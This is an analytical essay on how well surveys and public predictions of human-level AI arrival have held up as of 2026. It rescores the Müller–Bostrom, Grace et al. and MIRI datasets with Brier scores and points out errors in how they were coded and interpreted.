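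Three of the four groups in this survey gave median dates of 2048 or 2050 for HLMI, although people usually quote the survey as predicting it by 2040. The pooled median is lower because people from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) makes the same point. A preference for round numbers may also have kept the pooled median at 2040, if many people answered exactly that year. Counting each group equally, the average of the four medians is 2047. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives "2040-50", which is fairer than the single year.

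The table of surveys kept by AI Impacts gives the wrong dates for the most-cited authors. It lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all replies. The paper has 2024, 2050 and 2070, so the table puts the middle date for the field's leading researchers ten years too early.

Only seven people answered "never" when asked when the chance would reach 50%, but 28, or about one in six, did so for 90%. Counting those 28 answers as very late dates, instead of leaving them out, would move the date for a 90% chance beyond 2075.

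People who thought the question foolish were also less likely to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom tested for this bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers. Two came from the most-cited authors and were earlier than that group's median. The third came from the philosophy conference group and was 55 years later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that sceptics had stayed away, but three answers are too few to show much either way.

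Some of the spread in the dates comes from respondents' disagreement about what event they were forecasting. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of respondents' remarks, the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer wrote that he was not sure what "most human professions" meant. An anonymous respondent suggested that machines might already have reached the target if a separate program for each profession counted. Mark Bishop, a cognitive scientist, took the target to require a single system that could work across professions, and answered "never".

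### The probability given to 2026

The early-probability test estimates the probability each group gave to arrival by the end of 2026. For the Turing test at AGI-09, the median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. Six of the twenty years between them will have passed, so the estimate is 10 + 40 × 6/20, or 22%. For Winter Intelligence, the 10% date is 2028, which is still ahead. Sixteen of the 18 years from 2011 through 2028 will have passed, so the estimate is 10 × 16/18, or about 9%.

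| Survey and event | 10% / 50% / 90% dates | Chance by end of 2026 | Status | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, third-grade exam | 2020 / 2030 / 2075 | 34% | Met | 0.44 |
| AGI-09, Turing test | 2020 / 2040 / 2075 | 22% | Met at five minutes, open for longer tests | 0.61 if met, 0.05 if not |
| AGI-09, Nobel-quality science | 2020 / 2045 / 2100 | 20% | Arguable | 0.65 if met, 0.04 if not |
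| Kruel, science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 / 2035 / 2070 | 14% | Partly met | 0.74 if met, 0.02 if not |
| Winter Intelligence, virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 / 2050 / 2150 | 9% | Unmet | 0.01 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most human professions | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 19% | Unmet | 0.04 |

In Müller and Bostrom's sample, the estimates are 13% for the most-cited authors, 15% for the philosophy conference, 18% for the Greek association and 19% for the AGI conferences.

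Every group scores well on the two definitions that AI clearly hasn't met, because every group thought arrival by 2026 unlikely. A forecast of zero would have scored even better, so these good scores are very little evidence of who understood AI. On the definitions that AI has met, or may have met, the same caution leads to poor scores. Even the 34% forecast for the third-grade exam scores worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

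The percentages are also less solid than they look, because each is worked out from group medians. Suppose three people in 2012 give these dates:

- Ann: 10% by 2015 and 50% by 2060
- Ben: 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2030
- Cara: 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040

The median dates are 2025 and 2040, though no one chose both. Interpolating between those medians gives a 13% chance of arrival by the end of 2026. Interpolating each person's dates separately gives 20%, 18% and 8%, which average 15%. The error from using the medians is small here, but it can be larger when people disagree more.

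The same problem appears in real data from the Greek association, which had the earliest 10% date of the four groups and the latest 90% date. Its members may each have been very unsure, or they may have been confident but disagreed with one another, and either could produce these medians. With 26 replies, a few people could also have moved any of the dates. The gap between 19% and 22% doesn't support any conclusion, particularly because the two figures refer to different events.

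The arrival test separates the groups better, but it requires assuming when HLMI will arrive. If machines become able to do most human professions in 2040, the AGI conferences' median will have been exactly right and the most-cited authors' median ten years too late. If that happens in 2030, the medians will have been ten and twenty years too late, respectively. The most-cited authors' median would be closer only if HLMI arrived after 2045.

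### The forecasts closest to being met

The third-grade exam is the easiest milestone to judge. AI could pass such an exam well before 2026, so the median forecast of 2030 was too late. But the organisers described the milestone as solving problems as well as a third-grader, which could include tidying a room or working out why a friend is upset. Respondents who read it that way were forecasting something harder. The respondent who expected language processing alone to be enough for the exam better anticipated what the milestone would turn out to mean.

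How well the Turing test forecasts have held up depends largely on the length of the test. When some respondents at the conference asked which version the organisers had in mind, they were told to think of an hour-long test, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one through trickery. Jones and Bergen's games lasted five minutes. By that standard, the median forecast of 2040 was fifteen years late, and the nine people who expected a pass in ten to twenty years were right. For the one-hour version, those nine have until 2029, twenty years after the survey.

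Nobel-quality science is the hardest of the three milestones to judge. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely work of that standard. However, a person chose where to look for that proof, and experimental science involves much besides proof. If the milestone counts as met in 2026, the median forecast was nineteen years too late, and the third of the sample who expected it by the 2020s were right. It remains open for readers who require a discovery in physics or medicine made without a person directing the work.

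On a generous reading of the Turing test, the medians correctly placed the exam first, conversation second and great science third. On a stricter reading, great science may yet come before conversation, as one respondent had argued.

Kruel's interviewees had the most accurate median date. If AI met their definition in 2026, their median of 2035 was nine years late, a smaller error than for the Turing test or Nobel medians. Yet the table puts their chance of arrival by 2026 at only 14%, lower than the AGI-09 figure for either of those milestones, because they gave arrival by 2025 only a 10% chance and put another 40 percentage points on the next ten years. On a stricter reading, if AI meets the definition only in 2030, they will have given arrival by then a 30% chance, and their median will have been five years late. That would be a respectable forecast from 2011, though it comes from only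 20 people, about half of whom were probably AGI researchers.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level AI within five years. One named the Turing test, or the emulation of a primate's brain. If five-minute conversations count as a Turing test, that respondent was predicting a machine able to do virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. Another listed several possible milestones, including "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians". The proofs of autumn 2026 arguably qualify, which would put the deadline at 2031. A third named an AI that can do AI research at a human level, which does not yet exist. Several others named a machine with the intelligence of a mouse, a rat, a dog or an ape, but AI passed the Turing test without visibly going through those stages.

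### The routes respondents expected

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could tick as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Methods drawn from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
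| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body ("embodied systems") | 34.9% |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

An integrated cognitive architecture joins separate modules for memory, planning, perception and so on into one mind. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer.

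The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on very large datasets with very fast hardware. Fewer than 40% of respondents chose each of the three, and at most 35.5%, the share who chose datasets, can have chosen all of them. Cognitive science, the most popular choice, has contributed much less. One anonymous respondent complained that the list should have offered machine learning in general instead of neural networks. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, came close to the right combination in a comment that credited the field's acceleration to big data, growing processing power and AI techniques together.

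Respondents to the other surveys had similar blind spots. At AGI-09, more respondents favoured probability theory than any other single technique, and they strongly agreed that combining many approaches would work better than relying on one. When Sandberg and Bostrom asked how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a brain, there was no consensus. Eight respondents expected an extremely close resemblance, twelve expected substantial inspiration from biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial design.

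Müller and Bostrom's groups disagreed more about brain emulation than about any other method on the list. At the AGI conferences 46% of respondents chose it, while none of the most-cited authors did. By December 2026 it had played no part in building the leading systems, so the most-cited authors were right on this point, though the AGI group's earlier dates may turn out to be closer. If HLMI arrives in 2040, a respondent who chose that year because they expected brain scanning to be good enough by then will have been right by coincidence, which would be no reason to trust their next forecast.

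It is harder to say how many respondents reasoned like that. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Those who picked neural networks did not expect HLMI noticeably sooner, and those who picked embodied systems did not expect it later. Perhaps respondents based their dates on a general sense of how fast the field was moving, in which case a wrong guess about the method matters little to the forecast. The third of respondents who ticked "completely unknown" methods must have relied on something like this. The question was also imprecise. Almost 18% of respondents, about thirty people, ticked a box stating that no method would ever contribute, although only seven answered "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI.

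If the dates did not come from a view about methods, one likely source is other people's dates. Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, noted that the percentile surveys agreed closely, with nearly all the 50% dates between 2040 and 2050, and thought this was probably mostly because people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. Müller and Bostrom note a significant overlap between the people at AGI-09 and those at Winter Intelligence. They also remark that AI forecasts tend to be about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Kruel's median was about 24 years ahead and Müller and Bostrom's pooled median about 28. A group that keeps repeating the usual interval will eventually be right, and the surveys contain almost nothing that would distinguish such a group from one that understood what was coming.

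## The 2016 surveys of AI researchers and their dated milestones

The surveys up to 2013 gave dates for a distant event and contained very few predictions that anyone could check sooner. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about HLMI and 32 narrower tasks, most of which the respondents expected within ten years. These milestones make their Expert Survey on Progress in AI the best available test of calibration among the period's forecasts.

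### The sample and the main dates

Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published papers at the 2015 meetings of the machine learning conferences NIPS and ICML, and 352 of them (21%) replied. They offered payment for the twelve-minute survey and didn't mention its subject in the invitation, so people with strong views on general AI had no special reason to take part. Respondents had spent less time in the field than a random sample of those who didn't reply (8.6 years on average, against 11.1), but seniority had no clear effect on the dates people gave.

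The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Spreading the probability evenly between those years gives about 11% by the end of 2026. HLMI hasn't arrived, so the Brier score is about 0.01. As with the earlier surveys, this good score is very weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group about every occupation instead of every task, and its members gave far later dates. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of "full automation of labour" by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2138, 77 years later than the 50% date for HLMI.

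The dates for HLMI and full automation should be nearly the same. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as drawing blood, lifting patients, keeping records and calming relatives, so a machine that did every one of these better and more cheaply than a nurse could do the job. HLMI therefore can't arrive before full automation, though it could arrive slightly later if some tasks belong to no occupation. The respondents nevertheless put HLMI about 75 years before full automation.

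In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found a gap of more than sixty years in all three rounds of the survey. They wrote that they did not know the cause, but offered several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of "tasks" as mental work and "occupations" as including physical work. Others may have answered the occupation question with when machines would take over the jobs, rather than when they could.

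The preceding questions may also have influenced the answers. People who got the occupation version first gave dates for four particular jobs: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. In 2016 the dates for a 50% chance of automating AI research ranged from 80 years ahead among respondents who had studied in Europe to 124 among those who had studied in North America. Someone who has just estimated that their own job is about a century from being automated is unlikely to say that all jobs could be automated in 45 years. This probably explains a good part of the gap, but the dates for AI research still conflict with the 2061 date for HLMI, because HLMI must be able to do AI research too.

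In 2023 respondents also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. By 2026, AI had advanced further in mathematics and programming than in any other kind of work.

The gap most likely arose because many respondents had no date in mind and made one up when asked. A third of them said they had thought about the arrival of HLMI only a little or very little. The median answers for full automation were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These look more like ways of saying "not in my lifetime" than like estimates. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that people who build vision programs or robot arms may never have considered the question in these terms, in which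 case small changes in wording could change their answers a lot.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Answers also depended on the form of the question. The median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years among respondents who gave years, but only 30% among those who gave probabilities for fixed periods. Narrow tasks showed a similar gap. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance on AI writing a top-forty song within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5%.

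The effect was still present in 2023, when people who gave years put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years and people who gave probabilities put the same chance on it within 34 years. Grace and colleagues averaged the two methods, so a date such as 2061 combines two quite different sets of answers. A difference of a few years between this survey and another is too small to support any conclusion.

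### Differences by region

The largest difference between groups of respondents was geographical. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, or by 2046, while those who took theirs in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years, or by 2090. China and the United States, the countries with the most respondents, were nearly as far apart as any two countries, at 28 and 76 years. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's date.

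The gap was much smaller for some specific jobs:

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 13 years | 11 years |
| Retail salesperson | 10 years | 19 years | 20 years |
| Surgeon | 31 years | 46 years | 41 years |
| AI researcher | 109 years | 80 years | 124 years |
| All occupations | 104 years | 131 years | 169 years |

All the respondents had published at the same two conferences, and many of those who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere by 2016, so the regional groups are unlikely to have known different facts about machine learning. They nearly agreed about trucks, which companies were already testing without drivers, and disagreed most about the vaguest questions, where general outlook has more influence. By 2023 the difference between Asia and the other regions had shrunk to 11 years. If HLMI arrives before 2068, the midpoint between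 2046 and 2090, the Asian group's date will have been closer. That would support their outlook, but it would not be evidence that they understood the technology better.

The contradiction over AI research is greatest among respondents from Asia, who expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109 years.

### Etzioni's poll

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni also polled researchers in 2016, but chose a more senior group, the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Eighty of the 193 fellows replied. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, not human-level AI, and quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fellows then chose when it would be achieved:

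- within 10 years: none
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the title *No, the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity*. He combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, one of Grace's co-authors, and Stuart Russell disputed this in the same magazine. They argued that the answer "more than 25 years" covers 2045 as well as 2500, and that someone can choose it while thinking the danger deserves work now, as Russell himself had. Their objection is sound, because Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040 for HLMI, 24 years after Etzioni's poll, and superintelligence should take longer. Many of them could have chosen the same answer as most of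 the fellows without contradicting their own forecasts.

The poll is also hard to score as a forecast, because two-thirds of the answers have no end date. The fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. The six who chose 10 to 25 years will be right if it arrives by 2041. If it arrives around 2030, as some forecasters now expect, the other 74 will have been wrong, but the poll can't show whether by a decade or by centuries.

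### How Levermore scored the milestones

Patrick Levermore scored the forecasts for the 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey (*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*). Levermore used only the answers from people who had given years, because the earliest date in the other version of the survey was ten years ahead.

Grace and colleagues called a task "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore allowed a year for the work and looked at what respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. For each task, Levermore took the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of feasibility and assigned the highest of these probabilities whose date had passed. Tasks whose 10% date was still ahead also counted as 10%.

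For example, the median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker within five and a half years. AI could do this by 2023, so the penalty was (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. For writing simple Python programs, the chance was 10% within three years and 50% within ten. By 2023, only the first of those dates had passed, so the forecast counted as 10%. AI could write such programs by then, so the penalty was (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81.

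Levermore judged that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones, and thought the true figure was very likely between seven and fifteen. The respondents had expected about nine, by a rough estimate from the three dates for each task. Spreading the probability evenly between the dates also gives nine.

The two published versions of the scoring give different results. The one on AI Impacts' main website gives a Brier score of 0.21, and the one on its blog gives 0.19. The figure to use is 0.21, because it follows from the table of forecasts and verdicts published with it:

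| Forecast and result | Tasks | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, not met | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 10%, met | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 50%, met or not | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90%, met | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | | 6.80 |

The score is 6.80 divided by 32, or 0.21. Changing the verdict on one of the six tasks in the second row would lower it to 0.19, so the difference between the versions is no larger than the effect of one disputed judgement.

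Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well. Making every date 1.5 times more distant would have worsened their score to about 0.27, and making every date closer by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. Levermore therefore thought people should trust estimates slightly less if they were more than 1.5 times nearer or further away than the experts' own.

The respondents got the overall pace about right but were not much good at telling which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be feasible, and gave each task a 29% chance, would have scored 0.22. The experts also score 0.22 when their probabilities are spread evenly between dates instead of rounded down. Their ordering was better than chance, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gives a worse average score of 0.27, but their confident mistakes cancelled out the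 gains from their better guesses.

Five of the six tasks that AI did sooner than expected involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of difficult question and explaining moves in a game. The four tasks that AI hadn't done, despite a forecast 50% chance, were playing three computer games and folding laundry.

### The milestones in December 2026

Levermore's verdicts stop in early 2023. Since then AI has clearly met at least four more of the milestones, which makes fourteen:

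- **High-school history essays.** Alexander agreed with all ten of Levermore's positive verdicts and added this one, dating it to 2023, exactly the year with a 50% chance.
- **Everyday translation.** The standard was a fluent bilingual with no training as a translator, and by 2026 chatbots matched that in the major languages.
- **The Putnam competition.** This is a contest for undergraduates whose problems have known solutions. Systems that can settle famous open problems are well beyond it.
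- **Publishable theorems.** The task was to prove theorems fit for the top journals "routinely and autonomously", including choosing which theorems to prove. The hundreds of proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 satisfy the first part, even after its corrections. There is less evidence that AI can choose good theorems without help.

Eight other milestones are arguable: telephone banking, recognising an object after seeing one labelled picture, reading aloud as well as a voice actor, writing a top-forty song, imitating a particular singer, beating professional testers at every Atari game, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, and outrunning people over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. Even the judgements from 2023 are disputable. Levermore and Alexander both marked the Atari task as unmet, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites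 a 2020 paper on Agent57, a program that outperformed the human benchmark on Atari games.

There is no clear demonstration of the remaining ten milestones. Five involve playing games or learning them quickly. The other five are folding laundry, assembling any Lego set, writing a bestseller and two unusual translation tasks, one from a newly discovered language.

The end of 2026 is ten and a half years after the survey. Spreading the probability evenly between each task's dates, as before, gives the following comparison:

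| Chance given for the end of 2026 | Tasks | Number expected | Clearly met | Arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 52% to 68% | 19 | 10 or 11 | 8 | 7 |
| 7% to 12% | 4 | Fewer than 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 32 | 19 | 14 | 8 |

The total is again about right, since 19 lies between 14 and 22, but the respondents were not well calibrated. They were at least 90% sure of nine tasks, and AI had clearly done only four of them. They gave about a 10% chance to each of four others, and AI had done two of those. These opposite errors cancel out in the total.

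The Brier score is about 0.29 if all the arguable tasks count as met and 0.33 if none do. Both are worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every task a 50% chance. The result depends heavily on three game-playing tasks: StarCraft, Angry Birds and learning Atari games in twenty minutes. By 2026 laboratories had little reason to work on these, and one that tried might well have succeeded within a year, which is all that "feasible" required. Counting the three as met, along with the arguable tasks, lowers the score to 0.21. The laundry forecast is harder to excuse, because a robot that could do the task as fast as a shop assistant would have obvious buyers. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by about the end of 2021 and a 90% chance by 2026.

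### Large errors at long range

The two mathematical milestones show that a forecast can score well early and still turn out to be bad. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of reaching the Putnam competition milestone by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. For publishable theorems, the dates were 2026 and 2066. AI could do neither in 2023, so each forecast added only 0.01 to Levermore's total, among the best results in the survey. By the end of 2026 the penalties were 0.86 and 0.80, among the worst on the list.

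In 2023 nobody could have known whether a forecast of 2051 was sound or 25 years too late, because either way the milestone would not have been reached yet. Levermore warned that accuracy on near questions might be little guide to accuracy on distant ones, and the mathematics milestones bore this out. The Putnam milestone arrived in less than a third of the time the respondents had expected, and the theorems milestone in about a fifth, both far outside the range of a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

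The forecast for AI research may prove even further off. The 2016 respondents thought the chance of automating the job would reach 50% only around the end of the century or later. The job isn't automated yet, though OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by 2028. If machines can do the job by 2035, the European respondents' date will have been about 60 years too late and the North Americans' more than a century.

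These errors don't automatically carry over to the date for HLMI, but there is an argument that they should. The respondents who gave years put publishable theorems 50 years ahead and HLMI only 40. Those answers are inconsistent, because HLMI includes proving theorems, but they show that the respondents regarded research mathematics as one of the last things AI would master. If it came forty years early, the date for everything else may also be decades too late.

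The laundry forecast supports the opposing argument. Respondents were too pessimistic about mathematics but too optimistic about robots, and HLMI can't arrive until machines can do the last of the tasks. If the last tasks are physical, the two errors push the HLMI date in opposite directions, so a date of 2061 could turn out to be fairly accurate even though the reasoning behind it was wrong. The survey's errors are better evidence about the order in which abilities arrive than about when the last one will arrive.

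More recent forecasts also suggest that accuracy on short-range questions does little to predict accuracy on long-range ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI early and people who expected it late did about equally well on questions about 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated progress even over eighteen months, although they did better than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on political questions.

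### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with nearly identical questions and 738 respondents from the same two conferences. In October 2023 it expanded the survey to six conferences and journals and got 2,778 replies. Respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change in dates.

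| Event and chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved only one year earlier. It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over that same period, the dates for the 32 narrow tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If respondents had worked out the HLMI date from the tasks it requires, the two should have moved together. It seems more likely that ChatGPT changed their general impression of how close AI was.

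In 2016, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. In 2022, a new group of respondents put the 10% date four years later, at 2029.

The 2023 round included some harder tasks, and the new questions repeated the old mistake about mathematics. Grace and colleagues reported these times for a 50% chance:

| Task | Years ahead | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
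| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a machine learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

The last of these came true in about three years instead of 27. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the question gave as examples. But the question required the AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and a mathematician guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so OpenAI's result on four-dimensional spheres is probably a better match. Even in 2023, with GPT-4 available, researchers expected a robot electrician ten years before an AI that could solve a famous open problem.

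Experts still disagreed in a 2025 survey described by Sarma and colleagues. A quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* listed the results as "coming soon". More recent surveys used different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts who answered in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for an AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, but it suggests that many no longer see powerful AI as a distant problem.

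### Future dates for tasks already done

To keep the surveys comparable, AI Impacts left every task from 2016 on the list, including those that AI had since done. Alexander noticed that the 2022 respondents gave future dates for these tasks too. In 2019 the program Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. Three judges agreed that this met the poker milestone, but the 2022 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of reaching it by 2027. They also expected AI to sort unfamiliar images into groups and write simple Python programs by 2025, although it had done both in 2021.

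The question may have been unfair, because people who see a task on a list of future achievements may assume that nobody has done it yet, or that they have misunderstood it. Alexander checked this by looking at five tasks that no public system had done when people answered, but that ChatGPT could do about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had put them four, five, five, nine and ten years away. Across the whole list, the order in which respondents expected tasks to be achieved was only weakly correlated with the actual order, at between 0.1 and 0.2.

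Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a problem's difficulty, and would give the same number whenever they were asked. An answer of "about six years" for a fairly hard task looks very good if the task takes seven years and very bad if it takes three months. The dates would have moved back six years between the two surveys if respondents had reasoned entirely in this way, and not at all if they had held fixed beliefs about calendar dates and learned nothing new. The median task's date moved back three years, halfway between those two outcomes.

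This casts doubt on the good result that Levermore found. The 2016 respondents may have done well partly because the intervals they usually give happened to suit the next few years. If so, their success was no reason to trust the next set of dates, and the 2022 survey supports this.

Grace and her co-authors did not answer Alexander directly, but they concede much of his point in later work. They confirm that they kept the old tasks whether or not AI had done them, and they count the effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. AI Impacts calls the dates rough estimates but argues that they are still worth having, because policy has to rest on somebody's guess about the future. The respondents' mistakes are partly excusable because machine learning is a large field, and a specialist in computer vision had no particular reason to follow poker programs. But this also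 means that many respondents were not experts on the tasks they were asked about.

The 2022 survey improved on the 2016 one in mathematics. Its respondents moved the median date for publishable theorems forward from 2066 to 2037, and the date for the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027. Although they had missed that AI had already won at poker, they were almost exactly right about the Putnam, where the 2016 forecast was a quarter of a century too late.

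## Public predictions by named people

The 2016 survey results suggest that many respondents had no date in mind before they were asked for one. People who publish a date unprompted have usually thought about the question for longer, and readers can hold them to their answer for decades. But they are self-selected, because someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in two hundred.

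The main collection of such forecasts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Two researchers searched the literature back to 1950 and gathered 257 predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

### How a statement became a date

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, so "between 2030 and 2045" would become 2037. If a forecaster gave some year a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year, and if a statement combined several experts' views, he used the median. Some forecasters gave dates for partial or superintelligent AI instead of general AI. Armstrong did not adjust those dates because the two kinds were about equally common.

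Phrases such as "within thirty years" were harder to interpret, because thirty years might be the expected date or the end of a range. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives an example in which Armstrong's method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably mean much the same thing.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. Many still clustered 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range held 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). They saw no difference between the expert and non-expert predictions, and both looked much like the 15 predictions that had already failed.

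They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a half-serious idea that people predict a technology will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that point, so there is hardly any sign of the law. AI Impacts later checked whether older people predicted shorter waits, as they should if they are predicting their own rescue. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

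The disagreement did not surprise Armstrong and Sotala. Research on expert judgement shows that experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, but someone who predicts AI gets one attempt and no feedback for decades. They also distinguished progress by "grind", which comes from steady work and money, from progress that needs an insight. People can predict grind quite well. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though they thought the problem's age suggested it would not be proved soon.

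That proof came fourteen years later, and an AI did much of the work. The example supports their point about insight more strongly than they could have known.

### The spreadsheet error

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" there. That label applied both to experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons and to non-experts who relied on what experts had told them.

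An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that a misunderstanding of how he had coded the data had led to the false conclusion. The figures of 34% and 39% still describe when people expected AI, but they can't be used to compare experts with non-experts.

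Armstrong redid the analysis with the forecasters sorted by what they did, and Grace published the results:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

In the corrected table, AGI researchers look twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the popular interval. But the percentages are consistent with very small counts: 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others. If two of the AGI researchers had given later dates, the gap between them and other AI researchers would have shrunk by more than half. The correction removes the evidence that expertise made no difference, but the new figures are only weak evidence of a difference.

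### A smaller and narrower collection

AI Impacts also cleaned the data, which cut the 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results mistakenly recorded as one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries collected in a biased way, and some entries that were not about general AI. It added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

It also read the statements differently, recording where possible the latest year by which a person implied that AI was less likely than not, and the earliest year by which they implied it was more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037, while the median of Armstrong's single dates was 2030 with or without the deletions. One weakness of this method is that someone who remarks that AI will "obviously" exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting it for 3000. In this version, too, AGI researchers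 gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

About 70% of these forecasts came from three narrow sources. Muehlhauser (2016) counts 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the futurists, who had met on 1990s mailing lists, and 23 from Kruel's interviews. He gives the number of others as 29, which would make the total 75 instead of 65, so the right figure is presumably 19. Kruel published most of his interviews on a website that MIRI had created, so MIRI's searchers were very likely to find them. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers from the machine learning community would have found a rather different set of forecasts.

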